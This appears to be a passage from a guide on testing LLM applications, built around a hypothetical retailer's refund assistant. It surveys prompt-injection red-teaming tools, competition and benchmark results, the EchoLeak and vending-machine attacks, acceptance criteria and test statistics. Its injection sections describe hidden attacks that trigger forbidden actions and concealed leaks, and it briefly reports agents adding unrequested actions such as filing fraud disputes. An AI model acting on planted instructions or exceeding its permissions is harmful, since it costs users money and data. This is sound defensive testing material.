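Several open-source tools can automate most of the work of testing for prompt injection. Garak, from Nvidia, sends a model prepared attacks and checks each reply with a matching detector. PyRIT, from Microsoft, provides building blocks for custom attacks, including long conversations in which a second LLM plays the attacker. Promptfoo runs attacks and ordinary quality tests from a configuration file, so developers can repeat them after every change. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a more general framework for running and scoring evaluations, including those of agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents routine tasks in four simulated environments and plants attacks in the data their tools return.

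AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the result of a garak scan of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model resisted 253 of 256 attempts at one type of attack, so the attack success rate was about 1.2 per cent. The result is useful for comparing models, but the scan covered only that type of attack and tested the model without the retailer's documents, tools or filters. To test the refund assistant, the testers would have to connect garak to the finished application and write attacks and detectors specific to refunds.

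Some automated attackers now write their own attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The model sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. During training, it was rewarded for successful attacks, while the defending models were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their tasks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had studied, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of attempts each side made, and more attempts raise the success rate per scenario. A program can keep trying long after a person has moved on to an easier target. The result shows that human testers can miss most of a model's weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-Red is more skilled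 per attempt.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then used its attacks on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The refund assistant's testers could work the same way, since they have a copy to practise on, but they cannot use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

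People still do some work that the programs don't, such as deciding that a refund on a stranger's order is worth testing and noticing that attackers could get in through forwarded emails. People also invent attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a novel class of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by Zou, Lin and colleagues records that human participants had used much the same idea in a competition in spring 2025.

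This talent is unevenly spread. In the later competition, a single participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A retailer that hires two competent testers may therefore get a very different result than if it had hired that participant.

### Recent measurements on agents

The spring 2025 competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In a month, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke every policy at least once.

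Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on average, and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. These rates are all higher than the overall share of attempts that succeeded, which was about 3.4 per cent (62,000 of 1.8 million). Most of the difference is probably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts.

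The researchers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries per scenario, the success rate approached 100 per cent for most models.

The later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, concentrated on indirect injection. It was harder for attackers because an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the agent's actions, and an LLM judge scored the reply. The concealment requirement suits the refund assistant, because a customer or staff member who reads only a polite reply would not notice a second refund to someone else.

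In other respects, the attackers had an easier task than they would in real life. They saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Agents that used tools through text, as the refund assistant does, were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for coding agents. The correlation between capability and vulnerability was weak and could easily have been due to chance, so the retailer cannot assume that the most capable model is the least vulnerable.

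AgentRedBench, published in June 2026 by two researchers at the software company StackOne, produced much higher figures. In each of its 215 scenarios, a user asks an agent to do a routine job in business software such as Gmail or Salesforce. An attacking LLM writes text for a place outsiders can reach, such as a customer note, and the agent reads it during the job. The attacks exploit what the user left vague and avoid blatant commands. For instance, if the user asks the agent to email a summary to "the account owner", the planted note might supply a false address.

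The attacks succeeded in 32 per cent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and in 81 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash. They succeeded in 79.5 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from the same developer as Sonnet.

These numbers are not directly comparable, so they do not show that agents became ten times easier to fool between the competition and June 2026. AgentRedBench reports the share of scenarios in which an attack at least partly succeeded within five tries. Dingeto and Leeney also kept only the scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku, 215 out of 1,731 candidates, so they call the rates an upper bound and put more trust in the ranking of the models. One passage in the paper leaves out scenarios in which the attacking software broke down, while another counts them as failed attacks, which could shift a model's rate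 by a few percentage points.

Developers' own figures are far lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an August 2026 update in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection on the three versions of GPT-5.6, the average attack success rate was 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they are not the probability of a breach in a live product.

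Indirect attacks were more successful than direct ones in both OpenAI's tests and the 2025 competition, though the two kinds of attack ran in different scenarios. If the retailer can afford only one thorough test, it should probably cover attacks through emails and courier notes rather than the chat window.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Replaying the same attacks on every version of an application takes little work and makes the versions easy to compare, but a real attacker who meets a refusal tries something else. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which attacks adapted to the defence got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 per cent.

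The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, although people who could adapt their attacks had broken it in 13 scenarios. In contrast, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A fixed set of attacks is therefore much more informative if the attacks come from strong models.

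Dingeto and Leeney tried to separate the effect of adapting from the effect of trying again. In a sample of 96, retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attack, and letting the attacker learn from its failures added another 8.3. The margin of error for that second gain runs from −4 to 21 points, so adapting may have added nothing. Their attacker was also fairly limited. When an agent consistently refused to act, the attacker mostly reworded the same idea, which a skilled person would not do for long.

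The same problem affects tests of defences. Dingeto and Leeney built a filter that inspects text from tools before the agent reads it. They ran identical attacks on three models with the filter on and off, and the filter cut attack success from about 87 per cent to 11 per cent. The attacker had written those attacks without facing the filter, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone who could see what it blocked.

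OpenAI's 0.05 per cent figure has a related weakness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it in environments the model had not seen. The improvement is real for this kind of attack, but a different attacker could still find other gaps.

To address this, Gray Swan keeps holding competitions with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists several rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The retailer can do something similar on a small scale by giving a few good testers several days before launch to attack the assistant however they like. It can also keep its fixed set to catch old weaknesses that return.

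### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. As Dingeto and Leeney summarise it, a malicious email caused Copilot to leak a user's data without any action by the user. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would therefore not have helped.

Copilot was already on sale, and Microsoft had an experienced AI red team. There had also been a warning at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, when Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack that used a poisoned document and Copilot's own search tools to send login details out of a company.

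To find a flaw like EchoLeak, testers would have to send an email from outside the company, let Copilot read it during ordinary work, and watch for data leaving the system. They would not find it by typing attacks into Copilot's chat window, however many they tried.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attack success rates have fallen since then, but OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks are still around 3 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that reads thousands of emails a day could fail often if many of them were attacks.

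The main reply to Schneier is that an application can be reasonably safe even if its model is not. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding which actions it takes. In the refund assistant, a model without tools could read the email and fill in a form with the order number, the product and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code would check the form and pass it on. A planted instruction could still put a false reason on the form, but it could not request a stranger's address because the form has no field for that.

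With this design, a customer with an unusual problem that doesn't fit the form would have to wait for a human. The limits have to be tight enough to be useful. OpenAI's vending machine had a minimum price of 50 cents, which did little to protect an item worth over 100 dollars.

Clearer instructions also help. In AgentRedBench, two types of attack were designed to push the agent beyond limits the user had stated explicitly, such as an instruction to change only an item's description. They worked at most 2 per cent of the time on any of the eight models. This is encouraging, but the limits were only text and a better attacker might get further.

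Restricting tools does not stop an attack that needs no forbidden tool call. In another AgentRedBench attack, the agent reads a calendar entry and copies a malicious link from it into an otherwise accurate summary. The agent takes only actions that the user asked for, and the harm comes when the user clicks the link. The refund assistant could pass on a link from a forged delivery notice in the same way. The retailer could use ordinary code to remove any link that does not lead to its own website, and the testers could check this by emailing the assistant an outside link and reading the reply.

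## How is an AI application checked against business requirements?

An assistant that ignores every planted instruction can still tell an honest customer the wrong returns deadline. To find such errors, the retailer gives the assistant ordinary requests and compares what it does with the business requirements. Someone first has to define those requirements in enough detail to measure whether the assistant meets them.

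### From a vague requirement to acceptance criteria

Suppose the retailer's only written requirement is that the assistant "answers refund questions correctly". One tester might fail an assistant that sends an easy claim to staff, while another might call that a safe choice. The requirement also doesn't specify whether a correct answer can take two minutes. The retailer therefore breaks the requirement down into acceptance criteria, each with a measure and a threshold. The thresholds below are invented examples for a chat assistant.

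| Criterion | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of statements about deadlines, amounts and conditions that agree with the current policy | At least 98% |
| Policy compliance | Share of invalid claims that the assistant pays | At most 2% |
| Refusal of legitimate requests | Share of valid claims that the assistant refuses | At most 1% |
| Handover to staff | Share of cases reserved for staff that reach them | At least 99% |
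| | Share of routine cases that the assistant hands over anyway | At most 15% |
| Privacy | Replies or tool calls that reveal another customer's data | None in 1,000 attempts |
| Response time | Time within which 95% of replies arrive | 10 seconds |
| Cost | Average model cost per conversation | 0.20 euros |

Testers measure paid and refused claims on separate groups of requests. If nine in ten claims are valid, an assistant that pays every claim has an error rate of only 10 per cent across all claims, even though it never enforces the policy. Handover needs two measures because an assistant could meet the first threshold by sending everyone to staff, or the second by sending no one.

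The right response time depends on how customers reach the assistant. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people whose agents were in pilot or full use, and 66 per cent allowed response times of minutes or longer. Many of those agents work in the background for employees. A refund request by email can also wait a few minutes, but a customer waiting that long in a chat window will probably leave.

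### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The people who know a business best often leave out requirements that seem obvious to them. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of several companies turning their needs into tests. One firm that handles clinical trial data said it wanted to convert Word documents into a structured file format. The researchers learned in meetings that the job also involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to form fields and checking the result for conflicts. A test based on the original request would have passed software that was useless to the firm.

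*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter when an AI system builds the application. A coding agent receives the records of a simulated business and has to build a customer-service agent from them. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on conversations that the builder never saw. Agents built by Claude Opus 5, the best builder, passed 23.9 per cent of the tests, compared with 82.2 per cent for a reference agent written by experts.

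In some tasks, only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, yet the builders asked four questions at most. The benchmark was created by Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The company's own account, *Hyper-τ-bench*, breaks down the results for tasks that the reference agents nearly always passed. Builds scored 5 per cent when the builder asked no questions, 15 per cent when it asked one and 25 per cent when it asked two. This isn't a controlled experiment, since a builder that asks questions may be more careful in other ways, but care alone wouldn't reveal requirements that only the client knows.

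The builders also wrote their own tests, which reflected their misunderstandings. If a developer wrongly believes that sale items are never refundable, the developer's test will pass an application that refuses all such refunds. Experienced refund staff at the retailer should therefore write at least some of the tests.

### Setting thresholds by the cost of an error

A rule that the assistant must match 95 per cent of staff decisions treats all errors alike. In a test of 1,000 requests, it allows 50 errors. Suppose an unnecessary handover costs 5 euros in staff time, an unjustified refund costs 35 euros, and refusing a valid claim costs 70 euros, because the customer complains, gets the money anyway and buys less afterwards. Fifty errors would cost 250 euros if they were all unnecessary handovers, 1,750 euros if all were unjustified refunds, and 3,500 euros if all were wrong refusals.

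The same figures can be used to work out when the assistant should leave a decision to staff. If p is the probability that a 35-euro claim is invalid, paying it wastes 35p euros on average. Handing it to staff costs 5 euros. Assuming that staff decide correctly, this is cheaper than paying the claim once p exceeds 5/35, or about 14 per cent. For a 180-euro claim, the threshold is 5/180, or about 3 per cent. The assistant should also hand over a claim instead of refusing it if the probability that it is valid exceeds 5/70, or about 7 per cent.

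A model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so the retailer can estimate these probabilities from test results. If 8 per cent of the damage claims the assistant approves turn out to be invalid, the assistant can pay kettle claims on its own but should pass claims for 180-euro coffee machines to staff.

The harm from a privacy leak is harder to measure in money, because one leaked address could put someone in danger. The retailer might therefore accept no leaks and use ordinary code to restrict the order lookup. Testing alone can't rule out leaks, since 1,000 attempts without one are still compatible with a true leak rate of about 0.3 per cent.

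Staff make mistakes too, so their error rates are a sensible starting point for the thresholds, but few teams seem to use them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39 per cent had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and another 26 per cent said no meaningful comparison existed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow bereavement refunds for completed travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused.

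In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

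The decision doesn't specify what technology the chatbot used, and in 2022 it may well not have been an LLM, but the same test applies either way. An accuracy criterion that compares each answer with the current policy would have caught the error if someone had asked about a refund after travel. An automated check could also have found it by comparing the reply with the page it linked to.

An average score might have hidden the error, because one wrong answer about a rarely used fare hardly changes a 98 per cent accuracy rate. The retailer should therefore list every rule that promises customers money, test each one separately and require correct answers on every run. OWASP also has testers ask whether a price would be legally binding if someone used prompt injection to trick a chatbot into quoting it.

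### Building the test set

Past conversations provide realistic requests in customers' own words. Their outcomes are not always the right answers, because staff made mistakes and the policy has changed since. Experienced staff should decide each case again under the policy that applied to it, which is sometimes an old one. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the workflows of a large payments company, gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an incident from before it expired. Similarly, if the retailer cut its returns period from 60 to 30 days in March, it might still have to allow 60 days for returns to a customer who bought a kettle in February.

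Past conversations contain few unusual cases, so the testers write some themselves. These might include a claim on the last day of the returns period, a gift that someone else paid for, and refunds of 200 euros and 200.01 euros. For each case, the testers record what should happen and what must not. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks, likewise starts from workflows that specify both intended and prohibited effects.

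Listing prohibited effects helps catch assistants that do too much. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the company's banking tests, describes models that complete the right actions and then add others without permission. For instance, a model may also file a fraud dispute for a customer who only needs a replacement card.

To test a whole conversation, testers can have another LLM play the customer. A fixed list of messages can't do this because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to control the critical moments of such conversations and lets the LLM improvise the rest. In one example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the simulated customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

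Simulated customers are cheap and can test an assistant without breaks, but they may not behave like real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses an earlier customer-service benchmark, concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines the same problem on 165 tasks. The retailer should at least have some staff and customers try the assistant as well.

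The test cases also have to stay out of training. If some of the 20,000 conversations used for fine-tuning are also in the test set, the model may repeat what it learned. The testers should set their cases aside before fine-tuning and remove near copies, such as a follow-up email about the same claim, from the training data. Test cases can also leak in other ways. Princeton's public leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* dropped an agent's results in December 2025 because test examples had ended up in the agent's file of demonstrations.

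The supplier may have trained the model on public returns policies, and the retailer can't undo that. *τ^τ-Bench* replaced every policy value in two public sets of tasks to stop builders from relying on memorised policies. The retailer could do something similar by changing the returns period from 30 to 23 days in its test copy of the policy documents. If the assistant still answers "30 days", it isn't using the documents.

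The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by requiring an agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* later incorporated corrections from users, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, states that the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single right answer.

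Independent review can reduce such errors. For *τ-Knowledge*, two people who had not written the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their scoring program accepted valid solutions that took a different route and rejected deliberate rule violations.

Whenever the assistant fails, in testing or after launch, the testers add the case to the test set as a regression test, which shows whether a later change has brought the fault back. Developers who tune the assistant against the same cases for months will fit it to those cases, so the testers also need some cases that the developers never see.

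### How teams test the agents they deploy

Few teams are this systematic. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in pilot or full use. Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five had built a test set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

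Among the survey respondents who described their methods, 74 per cent used human review, 52 per cent used LLM judges and 42 per cent used rule-based checks. All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. Experts typically examined the answers in which the judge had little confidence and a random sample of the rest.

The interviews suggest some reasons for the lack of test sets. One team's AI agent for insurance got feedback only through delayed consequences such as financial losses. Another team had to adapt its agent so much for each client that a standard test set wasn't practical.

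Lu and colleagues found similar results at 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. Seventeen had little confidence that an update to the model or prompt had improved their product. Neither survey used a random sample, and practice may have improved since then. But the surveys agree closely enough to suggest that a retailer with a few hundred checked cases and written thresholds would be ahead of many companies already serving customers. A retailer that relied only on A/B tests and feedback would leave its customers to find the errors.

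### Test suites for regulated software

In healthcare or finance, a company may have to show an auditor which risks it tested for and how. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes six categories of risk, each with its own tests. The framework is based on a literature review and work on an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The examples below apply it to the refund assistant.

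| Risk | Tests | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert-approved answers, and checks that replies match the retrieved documents | The assistant omits a condition for returning opened goods |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the application should refuse or redirect | A customer asks how to treat a burn from a faulty kettle |
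| Privacy and security | Invented personal data planted in test records, injected instructions, and checks of the logs | An invented customer's address appears in someone else's chat |
| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of requests that differ only in a personal attribute | The same claim succeeds under one name and fails under another |
| Instability under change | A frozen set of cases, rerun after each change | After a model update, the assistant stops mentioning the deadline |
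| Adversarial use and misuse | Red-team attacks, then repeatable versions of those that worked | A courier note triggers a refund |

Out-of-scope advice is a separate concern from wrong advice. If a clinical assistant is only supposed to explain how to configure the software, a medical recommendation may break the rules even if it is correct.

Red-team findings become regression tests in two stages. During exploration, people or programs look for any input that makes the application break a rule. During consolidation, testers select some of the successful attacks and turn them into repeatable tests. For the courier note, they would save the note, the invented order, a check for any call to the refund service and the attack's original success rate of 14 in 100.

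The company reruns its frozen test set whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes. The checks detect broken conditions and ignore harmless changes in wording. For example, a new model may phrase the returns policy differently, but its reply must still contain the right deadline.

Zhou suggests saving time by matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new model supplier might call for the full set of tests and another round of red teaming, while a minor change to the prompt might need only part of the set. Testing less after small changes is reasonable for most software but risky for an AI application because, as Goh and colleagues noted, small changes to a system prompt can weaken a model's safety training. If the full set runs overnight without human help, the retailer has little reason to run only part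 of it.

The framework has not been tested across several organisations. It contains no specific metrics or thresholds, so two companies could both follow it and release products with very different error rates. Zhou does recommend that each company set its own thresholds and link them to actions such as blocking a release, so the retailer could combine these suites with limits based on the cost of each error.

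### τ-bench and its successors

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how well current models follow a company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on simulated customer service conversations for retailers and airlines. Each agent had a written policy and tools for changing a database. After each conversation, a program compared the database with the correct final state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

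Leading models now routinely score above 80 per cent on these tasks, according to Sierra, so newer benchmarks are harder. In *τ-Knowledge*, published in March 2026, an agent at a simulated bank has to find the rules, and many of its tools, in 698 documents. A task requires about 19 of them on average. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

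The best model at release completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks, and no model completed more than 13.4 per cent of them in all four runs. Even when the researchers gave the models the necessary documents directly, the best score was 39.7 per cent, so search was only part of the difficulty. Models have improved considerably since then. Sierra later measured 37.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same tasks, with 51.3 per cent at the start of December 2026.

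Despite these scores, a refund assistant may fail far fewer than half of its customers, because its policy might fill only ten pages and most of its cases are routine. The software around the model also makes a large difference. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one commercial agent product and 53 in another. Like the supplier's safety tests, these benchmarks are mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist of models.

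Checking only the final state also misses some violations, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the retailer's policy is to refund a returned kettle only after the parcel arrives. If the assistant issues the refund on Monday and the parcel arrives on Tuesday, the final records may look the same as if it had waited.

Zhao and colleagues therefore score each task from start to finish. An agent passes only if it achieves the goal, obeys the rules at every step and leaves protected records alone. In one task, an account holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20. An agent that spends all 60 fails, even if a later refund restores the balance. A program checks balances, receipts and the order of events, so the test needs no LLM judge.

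Across the 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B achieved its goals in 42.0 per cent of runs but passed only 32.7 per cent, because it broke a rule in more than a fifth of the runs that achieved their goals. The retailer can check for broken rules in the log of tool calls as well as checking the final order record.

### When the criteria change during testing

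*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know what they want from a model until they see its outputs, so acceptance criteria written beforehand may need to change. Nine practitioners in the study used a tool that turns people's grades of LLM outputs into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but as they graded, they added new criteria for failures they hadn't expected and reinterpreted old ones to suit what the model produced. The researchers called this criteria drift.

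At the retailer, graders might start with the criterion that every refusal must be polite. After 50 replies, one of them notices that the assistant apologises three times before refusing a claim, and starts marking this as a fault. The early and late grades now reflect different standards, so a pass rate that combines them is of little use. A team that wants to launch can also use drift as an excuse to drop a criterion that the assistant fails, by saying that it now understands the requirement better.

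Lu and colleagues saw a different kind of drift. Several of their partner companies raised their standards during the project because the agents had improved and business priorities had changed. More careful reading at the start would not have prevented this.

The retailer can deal with much of the problem with a trial round. Staff read perhaps 100 outputs, revise the criteria as often as they like, then finalize them and grade a fresh set. If they still have to change a criterion, they regrade everything and report the results under both the old and new versions, with the reason for the change. This makes it harder to lower a standard quietly, but it takes more staff time, and the fresh outputs may reveal another kind of failure.

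Some criteria are also much less likely to drift. The retailer can decide without reading any outputs that the assistant mustn't reveal a stranger's address or pay the same claim twice. Zhao and colleagues could set their criteria before writing any reference solutions because the criteria concerned things like balances and approvals. Tone and helpfulness are more a matter of judgement, so the retailer should expect to revise those criteria most.

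An application can fail its purpose even when it meets stable criteria. Suppose the refund assistant meets every threshold in the retailer's table. To avoid paying invalid claims, it asks for the order number, a photo, the barcode on the packaging and a description of the damage, each in a separate message. The simulated customers answer every question, but of 1,000 real customers with valid claims, 300 give up partway through. The assistant pays 99 per cent of the other 700, so only 693 of the 1,000 customers get their money.

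The 300 don't count as refusals because the assistant never refused them, and their short conversations lower the average cost. But the retailer built the assistant so that people with valid claims could get a refund without phoning, and about three in ten of those people did not get one that way.

An outcome criterion, such as the share of customers with valid claims who receive their money within two days, would reveal this. The retailer would have to measure it in a small trial with real customers, which Zhou also recommends for applications that directly influence what people do. But someone has to think of the criterion first, and may only do so after reading a few of the abandoned conversations.

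## How far can a test result be trusted?

Suppose the refund assistant gets through 300 test conversations without giving an unjustified refund. An assistant that fails in 1 per cent of conversations would still pass about one in twenty such tests, so the result rules out high failure rates but not occasional failures. It rules out less if the conversations resemble each other or the grader makes mistakes.

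### What a clean test rules out

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is about 1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

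One failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and three failures raise it to about 2.6 per cent. If the retailer's assistant wrongly refuses 3 of 300 valid claims, it meets an acceptance threshold of 1 per cent in the test, but its true error rate could be well over twice that.

The retailer could instead require the upper bound to be no higher than 1 per cent. With only 300 claims, however, good assistants would often fail. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half of what the retailer allows, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. With 3,000 claims, it would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

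Comparisons between versions need the same caution. If the courier note attack worked 14 times in 100 before a repair and 7 times in 100 afterwards, the repair may have had no effect. If an unchanged assistant with a true rate of 14 per cent were tested in two rounds of 100 attempts, the second round would have at least 7 fewer successes than the first about one time in ten. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns that one model's scores can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

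Running both versions on the same cases and comparing their results case by case gives a more precise answer, because it removes the variation caused by some cases being harder than others.

### Trials that share a scenario

Testers often reach 300 trials by writing 30 scenarios and running each one ten times, either unchanged or with ten different products filled in. If the scenario alone determines whether the assistant fails, all ten runs give the same result, so the test has only 30 independent trials. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

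Real tests fall in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that allows for related questions. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.) Miller applied it to a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gave, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only about a tenth.

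This method doesn't work when a test has no failures, because we can't tell whether failures would have clustered in a few scenarios. The cautious choice is then to use the number of scenarios, 30, in the formula.

Running each scenario several times still helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Compared with a single run, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the retailer would learn more from new scenarios.

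Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against lowering it to make repeated test runs agree, because this changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. If customers will use the assistant at its normal temperature, testers should too.

### Eight successes in a row

An average score doesn't show whether an assistant is consistent. τ-bench introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed. If each run has a 90 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

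A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, like the best-of-many figure for a patient attacker. If each run has a 90 per cent chance of success, pass@k reaches 99 per cent after two runs. It also suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but not an honest customer, who won't make the same refund request eight times.

Testers can estimate both from a limited number of runs. Suppose the assistant handles a gift return correctly in three of four runs. The four runs form six pairs. Both runs succeeded in three pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50 per cent. All six pairs include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formulas and notes that they hold only if earlier runs do not affect later ones. The retailer's testers therefore have to reset the order database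 and any saved customer summaries between runs.

Although most customers make a claim only once, running each test claim eight times helps the retailer see whether failures are random or confined to certain kinds of claim. If two assistants each succeed 90 per cent of the time overall, one might have a 90 per cent chance on every kind of claim, while the other always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. Their pass^8 scores, which measure how often all eight runs succeed, would be 43 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. The second is much easier to make safe, because the retailer can send the tenth kind of claim to staff.

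Current agents complete some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58 per cent of single runs and completed 47 per cent of the tasks in all 20. If every task had had an independent 58 per cent chance of success on each run, it would have completed practically none of them every time. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, the share of tasks completed at least once in 20 runs, at 94 per cent, but it completed only 18 per cent every time. A retailer that chose a model by pass@20 would have picked one of the less reliable ones.

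Some failures recur so regularly that a single run would usually reveal them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, and in one category 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right all three times. But a single run would often miss a claim that goes wrong one time in ten. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), published results too often rest on a single run.

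### Correcting an LLM judge

The calculations so far assume that the testers know which runs failed, but when an LLM judge grades the replies, it makes errors.

Two numbers describe these errors. Here, sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The retailer can estimate both by having staff grade a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. A formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests then corrects the observed failure rate:

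true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

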